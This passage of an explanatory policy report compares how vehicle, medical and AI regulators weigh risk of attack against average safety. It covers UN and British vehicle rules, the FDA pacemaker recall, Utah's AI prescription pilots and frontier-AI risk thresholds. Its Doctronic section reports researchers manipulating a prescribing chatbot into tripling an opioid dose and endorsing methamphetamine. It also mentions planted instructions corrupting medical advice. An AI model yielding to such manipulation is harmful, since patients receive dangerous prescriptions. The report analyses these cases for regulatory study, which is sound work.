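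The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its process for finding, assessing and dealing with threats throughout a vehicle's life. It then has to show, for each type of vehicle, that it has assessed the risks and protected the critical parts. The authority can refuse approval if the protection is inadequate. After approval, the manufacturer must keep watching for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

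*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page by Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes that these requirements closely match those of ISO/SAE 21434. The regulation covers cars, goods vehicles, trailers with electronic control units, and some small four-wheeled vehicles if they can drive themselves. Unlike the standard, it includes the manufacturer's servers in its list of threats. This matters for robotaxis because one server may send instructions to a whole fleet.

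Regulation 155 makes security a separate condition of approval, which a manufacturer cannot meet by showing that its cars seldom crash. The rule applies to ordinary cars as well as automated ones, so it was not designed to set how much attack risk is acceptable in return for fewer crashes. An authority has to judge whether the protection is good enough, and it can do so without knowing how many lives the car would save.

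### The UN rules on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first general rules for self-driving cars. The rules come in two versions, draft UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, because countries belong to two different agreements. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an overview by the law firm Covington, explains that UN Regulations become binding in the countries that apply them, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulations are templates that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can bring into their own law.

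Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the older agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. For the United States, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a slower route. Each country is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the template into national law, and a country that decides it cannot must explain why in writing.

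Both versions rely more on a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring after release than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News (2026) reported their two general requirements: manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The full phrase is "competent and careful human driver", a higher standard than average human driving, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

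The UN rules include a comparison with human drivers, but only as a minimum. A fleet that drove better than any careful person could still fail them if it posed an unreasonable risk for another reason. In this respect the rules resemble rule 2 of the German ethics commission.

A proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose one or more approaches to the comparison and explain how they had applied the concept. It doesn't presume that any approach is better than the others. One company might compare crash rates and another might compare reactions in simulated emergencies, and either could get a favourable result without including an attacker.

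The comparison with a human driver is also unclear for some attacks. An assessor can show an automated car an altered road sign and compare its response with that of a careful driver, who may notice that the sign looks wrong. For a forged brake command, the assessor can make this comparison only if the human-driven car is also vulnerable to such commands. The test of unreasonable risk fits this kind of attack better.

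The US car industry also prefers to test for the absence of unreasonable risk, but for other reasons. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most companies selling cars in the country, told NHTSA that nobody can yet measure whether a system matches a competent and careful driver, and that regulators should rely on the unreasonable-risk test until research provides a benchmark. It also objected to a draft requirement that the system's driving must not cause collisions, arguing that no driver can avoid every collision.

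The Alliance has an interest in rules that are easy to meet, but its point about measurement is sound. It is also awkward for the industry, because if regulators drop the comparison with human drivers, a company's low crash rate becomes one piece of evidence about unreasonable risk and no longer satisfies a separate legal test. NHTSA took the view in 2016 that a defect could create such a risk before it had hurt anyone.

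### How the automated-driving rules connect to Regulation 155

According to Inside Global Tech, the automated-driving rules require systems to include cybersecurity and the ability to update software. An earlier UN rule on automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, requires manufacturers to show that their protection against cyberattacks is effective by complying with Regulation 155.

Proposed guidance on reporting links the new rules directly to Regulation 155. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises the proposal, under which reports of security problems must align with that regulation wherever it applies. Manufacturers would also have to report any threat identified to a control unit that matters for safety, whereas an earlier wording required a report when an attacker had compromised such a unit.

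That would be a considerable improvement. If manufacturers reported only successful attacks, they would have nothing to report about a fleet that nobody had attacked, whatever its weaknesses. Reports of threats would give the authority some evidence before the first attack. But the same proposal deletes a separate item about manipulation of the channel that controls the driving system. The broader wording may be meant to cover this, but it might not cover a false instruction sent from an operator's own server if the manufacturer regards every control unit in the car as working normally.

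In January 2026, the UN's cybersecurity group was still considering security requirements for the automated-driving rules and changes to Regulation 155, including changes for remotely operated cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA informal group status report to GRVA*. A month earlier, the San Francisco blackout had shown how many cars can depend on the same remote staff, although nobody had attacked them.

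The EU already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles. According to the excerpt of the legal text on EUR-Lex, they require documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users, in the relevant scenarios and throughout its life. The lifetime requirement is relevant to attacks because a new method of attack can make a car unsafe after approval.

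### Britain's draft safety principles

Britain has gone furthest in writing the net-safety argument into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim is close to a legal version of positive risk balance.

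*Automated vehicles*, the consultation on the draft principles, ran from June 17 to September 9, 2026. It uses average safety mainly to choose how strict the driving standard should be. The government set the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver and rejected a higher one because it would have no agreed definition, add to the international requirements and delay the expected safety benefits. The last reason is the third premise of the net-safety argument, that waiting leads to more deaths. The consultation cites Waymo's crash and insurance results as evidence that automated cars can already be safer than the average driver, but warns that other companies may not do as well.

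When the previous government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% were against. Some opponents wanted a higher level of safety, and others doubted that automated cars could meet this one. Britain's law commissions had earlier offered three options, one of which was that a car be safer overall than the average driver. The draft's standard is stricter than that option. Under the draft, any data from human drivers should also represent people who are sober and attentive and who follow the rules, driving in similar places and conditions.

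The government considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions. Early fleets would be too small to produce statistically significant results, safety varies between types of road, and some police forces have had problems with their collision data. Collision figures would also arrive too late to help with the first authorisations. All four difficulties are worse for attacks, which are rarer than crashes and may not have happened at all by the time a company applies for authorisation.

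A good average is not enough to satisfy draft principle 6, under which vehicles should improve road safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" makes this less strict than the European Commission's ethics report, which would allow no increase at all. A fleet that saved 1,000 car occupants and killed 100 more pedestrians would probably still fail the draft principle. The principle could also protect a minority that attackers are likely to target if the government counted deliberate harm as a risk to that group, but it is unclear from the draft whether it would.

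Cyber resilience was among three subjects that people had suggested for the principles and that the government left out. It considers cyber resilience "best dealt with elsewhere", and refers readers to a separate document, *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*, for its emerging approach to cybersecurity. Software updates are missing as well, because the government plans to require them through conditions attached to each authorisation. The whole framework has several parts that could deal with an attack:

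| Part of the British framework | What it decides | How it could deal with attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval | Whether the vehicle meets technical standards | Check the design and the manufacturer's processes |
| Authorisation | Whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Require updates and shared learning as conditions |
| Operator licence | Who is responsible for journeys with no driver on board | Make the operator answer for remote staff and stranded cars |
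| Regulation in use | Whether the fleet stays safe | Demand data, investigate and impose penalties |

The principles leave out security, but ministers can still consider it. The transport secretary must have particular regard to the principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive safely, but the act does not make them the only evidence. However, an official who worked through the ten principles could approve a vehicle without asking what would happen if someone took control of it.

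The yearly report on the fleet has a similar weakness. In it, the transport secretary must assess whether automated vehicles have made the roads safer. A fleet with a serious flaw could receive excellent reports every year until an attacker exploited the flaw.

### Comparing the decisions

Regulators have used three broad approaches to security: treating a weakness as a defect, making security a separate condition of approval, and excluding suppliers that could pose a national-security risk.

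| Decision | Role of average safety | Treatment of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fiat Chrysler recall, 2015 | The company's clean record did not prevent a recall | Recall after one demonstration |
| NHTSA's final bulletin, 2016 | Benefits may guide how the agency uses its powers | A known hazard can be a defect before any failure |
| US connected-vehicle rule, 2025 | None | Ban on certain Chinese and Russian suppliers |
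| UN Regulation 155 | None | Separate condition of approval |
| UN automated-driving rules, 2026 | Driving must match a competent and careful person | Separate security duties, with a proposed link for reporting |
| British draft principles, 2026 | Helps to set the driving standard | Left to other parts of the framework |

In practice, the first two approaches differ mainly in timing. An authority using Regulation 155 can refuse a weak design before anyone buys it. NHTSA usually has to wait until a weakness is already on the road, as it did with the Jeeps, whose weakness Fiat Chrysler had known about for eighteen months. But defect law is more flexible, because it applies to any dangerous flaw, including one that nobody thought of when the standards were written.

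### What separation achieves

Treating security separately from average safety gives engineers a clear duty. Someone who finds a way to forge commands can tell the company it must deal with the problem, and a manager cannot refuse on the grounds that the cars save 138 lives a year. If the law accepted that excuse, the safest driving systems would be allowed the weakest security.

Assessing driving safety and cybersecurity separately also lets people judge what they understand. An expert in braking or in how pedestrians behave at junctions may know little about digital signatures, and vice versa, so two assessments by qualified people are likely to be better than one by somebody qualified in only one field.

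Separation also avoids an argument over p, because the company applying for approval would have an incentive to suggest a low figure. Under Regulation 155, the authority can instead ask whether the manufacturer found the likely routes of attack and closed them.

### What separation costs

The drawback is that nobody has to judge the combined risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stricter security review would delay the example fleet of a million cars by a year and halve the yearly probability of an attack from 1% to 0.5%. The delay would result in 138 additional deaths. If an attack would kill 1,000 people, the review would save an average of five lives a year and take almost 28 years to make up for the delay. If an attack would kill 10,000, it would save 50 a year and take less than three years. A security assessor who looks only at how well the cars are protected would make the same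 decision in both cases.

With separate assessments, a regulator may accept either the delay or the extra risk of attack without noticing that it has made a choice.

Some design decisions, such as whether staff can stop a robotaxi remotely, help safety and hurt security, or the reverse, and the company needs someone with the authority to decide. Otherwise the company may keep the remote stop because its safety case depends on it, and describe it to the security assessor as a fixed feature of the design.

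Both assessments may miss other attacks. When fifty people ordered Waymos to one street in San Francisco, a security assessor might have found no fault, because the orders were genuine and nobody broke into anything. A driving assessor might have found none either, because the cars drove properly. Under Britain's draft principle 8, vehicles should respond to instructions from emergency services and other authorised officials. Someone in a fake uniform could exploit this to stop or divert a car without hacking it. If driving assessors assume that instructions are real and security assessors look only at electronic attacks, nobody will test for impostors.

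Regulators could keep separate safety and security assessments and still require links between them like the ones Johnson and Kelly proposed. If a safety claim relies on genuine messages, unaltered updates or remote staff being able to do their jobs, the security assessor would have to show how the company protects it, or the safety assessor would have to withdraw it. A final reviewer could estimate how many cars one attack could reach.

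Countries differ in how easily their regulators could consider the two assessments together. In Britain, one minister decides on authorisation and could ask for both. Under type approval, an authority that handles both UN regulations could compare the two files. In the United States, NHTSA, part of the Department of Transportation, receives the crash reports, while the Department of Commerce administers the ban on Chinese and Russian suppliers. Neither department approves a car's complete safety case before sale.

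A lack of technical skill may be a greater obstacle than organisation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told NHTSA that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the UN template expects. It was arguing against approval before sale, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty. It also warned that US courts could force companies to hand over their safety cases in lawsuits. Companies that fear this may write less openly about weaknesses that reviewers need to know about to judge the combined risk.

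## How regulators of medical and general-purpose AI have treated it

Vehicle regulators have mostly treated attacks separately from crash rates. Medical regulators have sometimes had to weigh the risk of attack against other risks, because repairing an implanted device can harm the patient.

### Why the FDA asks about exploitability

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether many medical devices may be sold. Device makers normally estimate how likely each hazard is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. In its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA says security failures are hard to predict because someone may cause them on purpose. It therefore considers that "it is not possible to assess and quantify the likelihood of an incident" from historical data or modelling. It asks makers to assess exploitability instead, meaning how easily someone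 could exploit the weaknesses in a device or the system around it.

Exploitability serves the same purpose as attack feasibility in the car standards, but the FDA expects it to rise over time. If a hired tester can break into a device, real attackers will probably find it easier to do so as the device ages. Before a device goes on sale, its maker can either assume the worst case or justify a lower estimate that covers the device's whole life.

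The guidance also explains how a harmless-looking bug can become dangerous. An engineer could reasonably accept a fault that a nurse might occasionally trigger by accident, but an attacker could look for the same fault and trigger it continuously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 40 bedside monitors restarts by accident once every 100 days and is back within two minutes. The ward has a restart every two or three days, and a nurse can watch that patient in the meantime. If an attacker keeps all 40 restarting at once, the ward does not have enough nurses to watch every patient.

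The FDA asks medical device makers to plan for this kind of common-cause failure. An application should include a "multi-patient harm view", which describes how the device and its surroundings would resist or respond to an attack on many devices. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, has no equivalent because its analysis covers one vehicle at a time.

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance is not binding, but since March 2023 federal law has required makers of internet-capable medical devices to submit cybersecurity plans and a list of software components. The FDA accepts that no device can be completely secure, but holds that without adequate security controls there is no reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. A maker therefore could not offer good clinical results in place of the controls.

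### The 2017 pacemaker recall

In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, claimed that heart devices made by St. Jude Medical had security weaknesses. St. Jude disputed the claims and sued for defamation. A year later the FDA announced that an attacker could change the commands of certain St. Jude pacemakers, by then an Abbott product line. The Washington Times (2017) quoted the agency's warning that this could drain the battery rapidly or pace the heart wrongly.

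Abbott had a software update ready to fix security weaknesses in its implanted devices. The American Hospital Association (2017) reported that 465,000 devices in the United States were affected, that the update took about three minutes at a clinic, and that there were no known cases of patients being harmed through the weaknesses. Mulero (2018), in *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*, described this as the first FDA recall over cybersecurity risk.

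The update carried risks of its own. The FDA's notice, which iData Research's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* reprinted, called it a corrective action to reduce the risk of patient harm. The agency published failure rates from the manufacturer's earlier software updates:

| Problem during an update | Published rate | Devices affected if all 465,000 patients updated |
|---|---|---|
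| Device returns to its old software | 0.161% | About 750 |
| Device loses its current settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| Device stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

The FDA approved the update even though it could be expected to disable about 14 pacemakers and attackers had disabled none. A comparison based only on past harm would have favoured doing nothing. But most failures from the update would happen in front of medical staff who could respond, while an attack could happen anywhere.

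The FDA recommended that doctors decide case by case whether to install the update, after discussing its risks and benefits with the patient at the next regular visit. Neither the FDA nor Abbott recommended surgery to replace the pacemakers as a precaution.

This allows for differences between patients that an average hides. A failed update is more dangerous for a patient whose heart depends entirely on the pacemaker, and a prominent politician is more likely to be targeted by an attacker. Dick Cheney, a former US vice president, said in 2013 that his doctor had turned off the wireless function of his implanted defibrillator to prevent an assassination attempt.

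Waiting for the next visit was also reasonable because an attacker had to be near the patient. If someone could have attacked all 465,000 pacemakers over the internet, a delay of several months would have been much harder to justify.

Even the risk of updating was less certain than the percentages make it look. In an article on the recall, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported the views of critics who pointed out that Abbott had extrapolated the rates from other circumstances. They thought the FDA and the industry had missed a chance to measure what happened during this update. Such a measurement was possible because thousands of patients would have the procedure, but there was no comparable way to measure the rate of attack.

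### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Utah has taken a different approach to AI systems that prescribe drugs. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain state rules for a limited time so a company can test a product under supervision. In the first prescribing pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so much of the protection for patients has to come from the state's agreement with the company.

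Doctronic's proposal, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), relied on the AI's agreement with doctors. In a study of 500 online urgent-care visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, and the study's patients were ordinary ones who were not trying to deceive the AI.

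In a report shared with Axios in March 2026, the security company Mindgard described how it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the chatbot tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin, reclassified methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment and repeated false claims about vaccines. Aaron Portnoy of Mindgard called Doctronic's systems some of the easiest he had ever broken. Mindgard had contacted Doctronic in January, but Doctronic's support system twice closed the ticket, and the researchers said the flaws remained.

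Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, replied that the Utah programme has strict eligibility rules and checks, and excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin regardless of what appears in a conversation. The agreement supports his reply. Under it, the AI can only renew a prescription that a clinician has already written, and cannot change the treatment. The AI checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label or bottle, and the prescription's latest details in a pharmacy network.

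Mindgard showed that a user could change what the AI concluded, while Doctronic argued that other checks would stop a dangerous conclusion from becoming a prescription. Mindgard did not show that anyone could have obtained OxyContin in Utah. But Doctronic's defence holds only if ordinary software enforces the rules and the AI cannot override them. The list of permitted drugs also includes blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, so a bad renewal could hurt someone even if no opioid is involved.

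Security researchers had already shown in laboratory studies that planted instructions can corrupt medical advice. Yet the agreement's cybersecurity clause mainly concerns data leaks. It requires the company to follow general good practice and keep up with new threats, but sets no test of whether someone can manipulate the AI into a bad decision. The proposal's performance benchmarks include agreement with doctors, requests for human review and patient satisfaction, and a service could do well on all of them while still being easy to manipulate.

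### The state's response

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged the report in an update on the pilot, published on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office concluded that the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users" and that hard stops prevented unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. It knew of no serious safety incident after about three months.

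The hard stops are the stronger part of this answer because they apply to everyone. A finding about typical users is weak evidence about people who set out to manipulate the system. Such people could hurt others by using another patient's identity or obtaining drugs for somebody else.

On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day, on the grounds that a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good reason not to stop the pilot in its first phase, but it will not apply once the reviews become less frequent.

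Results from the first five months were mostly reassuring about ordinary errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. Counting a second physician's opinion raised agreement to 97%. Physicians judged 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious. The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, though Utah has started an independent review. Slides from the State of Utah show that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, and that one drug had come off the list.

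Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would probably increase its agreement with doctors, but it might also make the system easier to manipulate into approving a bad request. Measuring agreement only on honest patients' requests would not detect that problem.

Utah has also compared the pilot with ordinary medical practice. When critics asked whether the AI should have access to a patient's full medical record, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered how much information doctors usually have when they renew prescriptions. This is a fair baseline, and people lie to doctors too. But a trick that works on one doctor may fail on the next, whereas anyone can try a trick that worked on the AI again on the same system, at any hour.

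### What sampling can catch

In October 2026 Utah added three more health pilots, which ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) described as covering acne prescriptions, refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The acne service, from a company called Nolla Health, can issue a patient's first prescription as well as renew one. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reported that the pilot lasts a year and covers only topical treatments, which patients put on their skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, described three stages of physician review, similar to Doctronic's:

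| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may issue | Renewals, from a list of 191 drugs | New prescriptions, from a short list of topical acne treatments |
| Physician approves first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

The Doctronic column follows the signed agreement. Fierce Healthcare described the second phase as a check of only 10% of cases, which would be much weaker.

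These reviews are a sensible way to measure ordinary errors. If physicians found no serious mistake in Nolla's first 500 patients, they could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate of such mistakes was below about 0.6%. Weekly samples could then show whether the rate was rising. In a hypothetical case where 2% of prescriptions contain a minor mistake and a physician checks 40 a week, ten weeks of checks would find about eight mistakes, enough for a rough estimate of the rate.

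Sampling is much worse at catching an attacker. In the same example, someone who manipulates the AI once has a 90% chance of avoiding that week's sample, and someone who does it ten times still has a 35% chance. Even a physician who reviews a manipulated case may see nothing wrong, because the attacker supplied the answers in the file.

The short list of drugs limits what an attacker can gain, though it does not make manipulation less likely. If separate software enforces the list, someone who gained complete control of the AI's decisions could still obtain only a topical acne treatment. The list would have to exclude isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, and a pilot limited to topical treatments does so. In the earlier formula, a short list lowers A, the worst harm that an attack can do.

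The limit applies to each prescription, so an attacker might still obtain many of them under stolen identities. It also doesn't protect patients' records, and it protects less whenever the company adds a more dangerous drug, even if the AI's error rate stays the same. Pavelle has said Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs to its list once the system proves safe. A low error rate would support that decision for honest patients, but the state would need separate evidence on how well the system resists manipulation.

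### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes security a separate requirement across many industries. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, including many that affect people's health, jobs or access to credit, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle.

Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions. For robustness, the system must cope as well as possible with errors and faults, for example by having a backup. For cybersecurity, it must resist attempts by outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance. The article lists several attacks specific to AI, including tampering with training data and designing inputs that make a model fail.

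A very accurate system that is easy to manipulate would therefore not comply. But the word "appropriate" leaves a lot to judgement, and Article 15 sets no maximum success rate for attacks. The technical standards that are supposed to supply more detail are late. The article was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone this to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The article largely doesn't cover cars, because the act leaves them to vehicle approval law.

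The act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. For the most capable models, these include testing against attacks, reducing risks to society as a whole and protecting the model from theft.

### Thresholds and marginal risk

General-purpose models have no crash rate, so their developers ask how much a model would help someone cause a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack. There are two main ways to judge this.

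An absolute threshold is a level of capability or risk that a model must not pass without strong safeguards, regardless of what other tools are available. Under a marginal-risk argument, releasing a model is acceptable if it adds little harm beyond what existing tools already make possible. This resembles the net-safety argument, but it counts only added harm and doesn't require showing that the model makes anyone safer. The misuse safety case combines the two approaches by setting a fixed limit on the harm that an assistant adds.

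The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which experts drafted for the European Commission and published in July 2025, relies mainly on thresholds. Developers who sign its safety chapter define levels of risk in advance, mostly by what a model can do, and leave a safety margin. They may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code also allows a narrower form of comparison, in which a developer can do less testing if a new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has been through the full process. The earlier model must itself have acceptable risks, so a developer can't justify a release by showing that a competitor's model is riskier.

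Developers' own frameworks have given comparisons more weight:

| Document | Baseline | Effect of a favourable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | An earlier model with acceptable risks | Less testing |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | What was possible in 2021 | OpenAI need not track the capability as a severe risk |
| The same framework | A rival's high-risk model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own requirements |
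| Meta's framework, February 2025 | Whether the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe | The model avoids the highest risk level |
| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 | A rival that passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own safeguards |

OpenAI would relax its requirements only after confirming that the risks had really changed, announcing the decision publicly, and checking that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already created a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others continued.

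Supporters of measuring marginal risk have a good case for using some baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that evidence that a model gives harmful information is not enough to show that the model is dangerous. Researchers must also check what people could find with a search engine. Without that comparison, a regulator might restrict a useful model and prevent no attacks.

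Critics answer that small additions accumulate. Suppose misuse of existing tools causes $100 million of expected damage a year, and each new model adds 5% to the current total. Ten developers in a row could release a model under the $10 million limit from the earlier misuse example, because none would add more than $8 million, but expected damage would reach $163 million a year. If each developer measured the increase from the original $100 million instead, the second model would exceed the limit.

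A fixed baseline prevents this but can seem unfair to the second developer, since withholding its model would not remove the first developer's model. Each developer may be right that its own decision changes little, even though the decisions together change a lot. A regulator can address this by applying the same limit to every developer, which no single company can do.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines catastrophic risk to exclude information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that information was already available.

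Critics also object that the availability of information elsewhere is a poor measure of how much a model helps. A model can find the facts a novice needs, explain them and correct the novice's mistakes, even if a library already holds all of those facts. Developers can test this by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do. These trials measure the average help to participants, and a determined group might learn to get much more help from the same model. A small average difference is therefore weak evidence about the attackers who matter most.
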